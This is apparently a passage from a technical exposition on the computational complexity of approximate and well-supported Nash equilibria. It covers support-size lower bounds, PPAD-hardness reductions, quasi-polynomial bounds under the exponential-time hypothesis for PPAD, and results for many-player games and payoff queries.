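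Suppose each player uses at most k actions in an ε-WSNE with ε below 1. Suppose also that for every k rows some column beats them all, and for every k columns some row beats them all. Then:

1. Each player has an action that earns 1 against the opponent's strategy.
2. Every action in use must therefore earn at least 1 − ε, which is more than zero, so it beats at least one action that the opponent uses.
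3. Starting from any action in use, one can follow arrows forever without leaving the two supports. They contain at most 2k actions, so the path must eventually return to an action it has already visited. The graph therefore has a cycle of at most 2k arrows.

If for any k actions of one player a single opposing action beats them all, and the game has no cycle of 2k arrows or fewer, then it has no ε-WSNE with supports of size k or less. This argument does not rule out an ε-NE with supports that small, since an ε-NE can include actions that beat nothing the opponent uses.

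Conversely, a cycle of 2k arrows gives a (1 − 1/k)-WSNE. Each player mixes evenly over their k actions in the cycle. Each of these actions beats at least one of the opponent's k actions, so it earns at least 1/k.

It remains to find graphs with both properties. They are hard to combine because a graph in which every small group loses to some action must have many arrows, and many arrows tend to create short cycles. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou had conjectured that no such graphs exist beyond some fixed size, and the early 5/6 guarantee relied on this conjecture. Anbalagan and colleagues disproved it using modular arithmetic.

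Take the numbers 0 to 6, counted modulo 7, and let a beat b if a − b is 1, 2 or 4. Every number from 1 to 6 is a difference between two members of {1, 2, 4}, so any two numbers lose to a common third. For example, 0 and 1 both lose to 2. No two numbers beat each other, because no two members of {1, 2, 4}, even the same one taken twice, add up to a multiple of 7. So the shortest cycle has three numbers, such as 0 beats 6, 6 beats 4 and 4 beats 0.

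The circle becomes a game in which each number is both a row and a column. Row a earns 1 against column b if a beats b or a = b, and column a earns 1 against row b if a beats b. All other payoffs are 0. No pair of single actions is an ε-WSNE for any ε below 1, but the players can reach a smaller ε by mixing two actions each. If the row player mixes evenly between 0 and 6 and the column player between 0 and 4, all four actions earn 1/2. Another row earns 1, the highest possible payoff, so this is a 1/2-WSNE.

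Ruling out longer cycles requires a larger circle. A theorem by Haight in number theory gives, for every k, a set whose differences cover the whole circle although no k of its members, with repetition allowed, add up to zero. To handle groups of more than two, the proof replaces "a beats b" with "a leads to b in at most a few arrows", so that one number can beat a group through a chain of intermediate ones. The sizes grow very quickly. To exclude supports of three actions, the proof uses a set in which no 479,001,600 members add up to zero.

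Anbalagan and others showed in 2013 that, for ε below 2/3, some win-lose games need supports whose size grows at least as fast as the cube root of log n. That cube root is less than three for a million actions, far below the upper bound of order (log n)/ε².

These games are easy to solve even though their well-supported equilibria need many actions. All numbers on the circle play the same role, so each row beats equally many columns and each column beats equally many rows. It is therefore an exact equilibrium for both players to mix evenly over all their actions. The theorem rules out algorithms that search only small supports. The 1/2 + δ algorithm is consistent with this because it takes its strategies from linear programs, and those strategies can have supports of any size.

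### Why hardness proofs use the support condition

Researchers prove that finding equilibria is hard by building games whose equilibria solve another hard problem. The players' strategies in these games must represent the steps of a computation, and the support condition makes this representation exact.

Suppose player v wants to do the opposite of player u, and each chooses between actions 0 and 1. If u plays 1 with probability p, then v earns 1 − p from playing 1 and p from playing 0. In a 0.1-WSNE, when p is below 0.45, action 0 earns over 0.1 less than action 1, so v never plays it. When p is above 0.55, v never plays action 1. Player v therefore acts as a NOT gate that turns an imprecise input into an exact 0 or 1, provided p is outside the range 0.45 to 0.55. In a 0.1-NE, v's output can be much less clear. For example, at p = 0.4, action 0 earns 0.2 less than action 1, but v can still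 play it up to half the time.

When p is between 0.45 and 0.55, v can do anything. Some range like this is unavoidable, because every game has an equilibrium, even when no assignment of bits satisfies all the players. For example, if three players in a ring each want to differ from the next, no assignment of bits works, and in equilibrium all three mix evenly. Hardness proofs therefore need a third value for variables that are not clean bits. The Pure-Circuit problem, described in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026), allows each variable to be 0, 1 or undecided. Besides ordinary logic gates, it has a gate called PURIFY with one input and two outputs. If the input is a bit, both outputs copy it. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be a bit.

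In a two-player game, each player has to represent many variables. Chen and colleagues represent each variable by a pair of actions, and the split of probability within the pair gives the variable's value. Additional payoffs, similar to those in matching pennies, make each player spread probability roughly evenly over the pairs. With K pairs, each gets a probability of about 1/K, so a gate can change payoffs only by an amount of order 1/K. The support condition forces a clean bit, with all of a pair's probability on one action, only if ε is smaller than that.

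Finding an ε-WSNE of a two-player game is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks like a fixed power of 1/n. The same is true of finding an ε-NE, because the pruning lemma turns an ε²/8-NE into an ε-WSNE, and replacing ε by ε²/8 only changes the power. The problem remains hard when all payoffs are 0 or 1, as Deng and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work.

### Why a constant ε takes quasi-polynomial time

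The standard PPAD-complete problem is called End of a Line. Two circuits define a graph on all strings of m bits. One computes the next string after any string, and the other computes the previous one. The string of all zeros starts a line, and the task is to find another string where a line starts or ends. Such a string must exist, but walking along the line can take up to 2^m steps.

Under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, solving End-of-the-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the length of the description of the circuits that define the instance. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by a factor of a fixed power of log n. If the hypothesis holds, finding an ε-NE of a two-player game can't be PPAD-hard for constant ε. If it were, a polynomial-time reduction would turn an instance of size n into a game with n^c actions, and the sampling search would solve it in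 time 2^O(log² n). For constant ε, the strongest lower bound on running time that one can hope to prove is quasi-polynomial.

In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε above zero, finding an ε-NE takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), assuming the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD. This nearly matches the running time of the sampling search. Every ε-WSNE is an ε-NE, so finding an ε-WSNE for the same ε takes at least as long.

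The proof starts from a continuous function f on points with about n coordinates, whose fixed points reveal solutions to End of a Line. Alice's mixed strategy represents one point and Bob's another. Alice's payoff is higher the closer her point is to Bob's, and Bob's is higher the closer his point is to f of Alice's, so the strategies form an approximate equilibrium only near a fixed point. Each action specifies a block of roughly √n coordinates, because specifying a whole point would require too many actions. This gives each player about 2^√n actions. As in the birthday paradox, two random blocks of √n coordinates out of n share about one coordinate, which is enough for the payoffs to compare the two points.

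An ε-NE lets the players put a little probability on very bad actions, so some of the coordinates may be completely wrong. The fixed-point problem must therefore stay hard even when a small fraction of the coordinates is wrong. Rubinstein achieves this with error-correcting codes and probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which are proofs in which a reader can detect errors by checking only a small part. Requiring well-supported equilibria would not avoid this difficulty because, by the pruning lemma, the two notions are equally hard when ε only has to be some constant.

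The theorem's constant is tiny and unspecified. No known result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an ε-WSNE in two-player games when ε is between that constant and 1/2, for example 0.1 or 0.49. For ε-NE, the open range runs from the same constant to about 0.309.

### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

The hypothesis for PPAD was modelled on the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the ordinary hypothesis is false, and Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), up to polynomial factors.

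Deng and colleagues explain why the new algorithm does not refute the PPAD version of the hypothesis. It divides the exponent by less than a power of log n, and the tilde in the original statement already allows such factors. The algorithm also speeds up End of a Line, because a line's end can be described by a logic formula whose number of variables is proportional to the size of the circuits. It would therefore refute a version of the hypothesis that required time 2^(cn).

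Rubinstein's conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-NE for small constant ε would hold even if End of a Line could be solved much faster than hypothesized. His reduction turns an instance of size n into a game with N = 2^(n^(1/2+o(1))) actions per player, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the game would solve the instance in time 2^(n^(1/2+o(1))). If End of a Line required only 2^(n^0.75) time, finding an ε-NE would still take about N^√(log N) time.

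Other results did lose the assumption they rely on, including the lower bound for free games in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026), which relies on the ordinary hypothesis. The paper's lower bound for equilibria, a different problem, relies on the PPAD hypothesis, which is still intact.

### The PCP theorem for PPAD

Rubinstein needed a special construction because nobody had proved a general PCP theorem for PPAD. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) had conjectured one in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* for games with many players, where each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. Under the conjecture, it is PPAD-hard to find a strategy profile in which all but a small fraction of the players have small regret.

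In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof with a quasilinear reduction, meaning that the constructed instance is larger than the original only by a factor of some power of log n. If the reduction squared the size of the instance, a running-time lower bound of 2^n would become only 2^√m for the constructed game with m players. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) distinguishes the original quasilinear statement from a weaker one that allows any polynomial-time reduction. It uses the weaker one, which it still states as an assumption.

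For two-player games, the theorem's main contribution is how computing time depends on ε. Golowich proves, assuming the PCP conjecture and the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, that finding an ε-NE takes time N^((log N/ε²)^(1−o(1))) when ε shrinks slowly as the game grows. With the conjecture proved, only the hypothesis remains an assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model generated the results in Golowich's paper.

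Earlier methods gave an exponent of only (log N)/ε, which at ε = 0.01 is smaller by a factor of 100. The reason lies in the blocks:

1. If both players use blocks of k coordinates out of m, two blocks share about k²/m of them, so the payoffs that test the solution have a weight of about k²/m. The tolerance ε can't be larger than that.
2. Since log N is about k, this gives m ≈ (log N)²/ε. Solving the original problem takes time of about 2^m, which is N^((log N)/ε).
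3. Golowich gives one player large blocks and the other small blocks of t coordinates. The player with large blocks may use only a small, carefully chosen set of values for them, so both players still have only about 2^t actions.
4. The payoffs then have a weight of about t/√m, which is larger than t²/m. With ε ≈ t/√m and log N ≈ t, m is about (log N)²/ε², and the exponent rises to (log N)/ε².

This bound also applies to ε-WSNE. Since the sampling search finds an ε-WSNE directly, the running times for the two notions have the same exponent, up to the o(1) term. The square that pruning introduces comes from converting one kind of equilibrium into the other, and searching directly for a well-supported one avoids it.

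The new theorem gives no useful value for the fraction of violations it tolerates, but that fraction has upper limits. In a common formulation, a generalized circuit has variables between 0 and 1 and gates that compute sums, comparisons and logic, each within an error of ε. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that if more than a fifth of the gates may fail, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem for every ε above zero. For Pure-Circuit instances in which each variable feeds one gate, allowing an eighth of the gates to fail is enough for a polynomial-time algorithm.

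Their method also finds partly well-supported equilibria. In polymatrix games with a fixed number of actions, if each player's payoff depends on at most two others, it finds in polynomial time a profile in which about three quarters of the players use only exact best responses. The guarantee does not cover the remaining players.

### More than two players

ε-NE and ε-WSNE differ much more in graphical games than in two-player games. When each player has two actions, playing each with probability 1/2 always gives a 1/2-NE, while finding an ε-NE is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2. For ε-WSNE, this hardness holds for every constant ε below 1, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1.

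The NOT gate suggests why the threshold is 1. If player u always plays 0, player v earns 1 from playing 1 and nothing from playing 0. The support condition therefore requires v to play 1 for any ε below 1. An ε-NE lets v play 0 with probability up to ε, so at ε = 1/2 the output can carry no information.

With a fixed number of players and a complete payoff table, polynomial-time algorithms guarantee a (1 − 1/k)-NE for k players, and better guarantees exist for small k. These guarantees approach 1 as k grows. Deng and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD holds. For every ε below 1, finding an ε-NE then takes quasi-polynomial time for some number of players. For ε = 0.9, that number must be at least 11, because a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a 0.9-NE for ten players.

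The reduction starts from a two-player game that is hard at some small ε. Each player in the new game proposes a sequence of action pairs for the original game. In each round, a filter marks down the sequences whose current pair does badly against the mixture of all proposals. A player wins 1 only if the filter never marks their sequence down, and the filter is strict enough that the players win little on average. If the proposals never come close to an equilibrium of the original game, any player could win almost 1 by proposing the best pair in each round. The players' regret would then be close to 1, so any profile with less regret yields an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

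| Game | Finding an ε-NE | Finding an ε-WSNE |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | Polynomial time at about 0.309; quasi-polynomial time needed at a tiny constant | Polynomial time just above 1/2; quasi-polynomial time needed at the same constant |
| Enough players, depending on ε | Quasi-polynomial time needed for every ε below 1 | Same |
| Graphical, two actions per player | Trivial at 1/2; PPAD-hard below | PPAD-hard for every ε below 1 |

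The lower bounds for two or a fixed number of players assume the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

### Relative error and payoff queries

Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard at a constant ε, even in two-player games, when error is relative, meaning that an action's gap is divided by the best-response payoff. Daskalakis proved this in 2013 for well-supported equilibria, using games with both positive and negative payoffs. Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* extended the result to games with only positive payoffs.

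Relative error behaves differently from additive error because the payoffs at stake are small. When a player spreads probability over K pairs of actions, each gate controls payoffs of order 1/K. With an additive tolerance of 0.01, players can ignore these payoffs once K is in the hundreds. But the differences can be large relative to a best-response payoff that is also of order 1/K, so a constant relative tolerance still forces clean bits. The proofs must keep the payoffs that make players spread their probability evenly from swamping these small differences.

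The sampling argument fails for the same reason. A sample of κ actions estimates every payoff to within ε/2, but a relative error of ε on a payoff of 1/K requires an accuracy of about ε/K. That takes many more than K draws, and K can be of the same order as the number of actions. Daskalakis concluded that no version of the sampling lemma holds for constant relative error.

Some lower bounds need no unproved assumption because they apply to the number of payoffs an algorithm must look up, not the number of steps it takes. In a two-player game with n actions per player, this number is at most n², the size of the payoff table. With n players who have two actions each, the table has 2^n cells, and Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε, finding an ε-NE takes 2^Ω(n) queries, even if a small fraction of the players may have large regret. Chen, Cheng and Tang had earlier proved an almost exponential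 bound.

Babichenko and Rubinstein later proved that if each player knows only their own payoffs, the players must also exchange exponentially many bits to find an ε-NE. When n players with two actions each play repeatedly, follow an uncoupled rule and observe each other's actions, they exchange at most n bits per round, so in some games they need exponentially many rounds to reach an ε-NE. Reaching an ε-WSNE takes at least as many.
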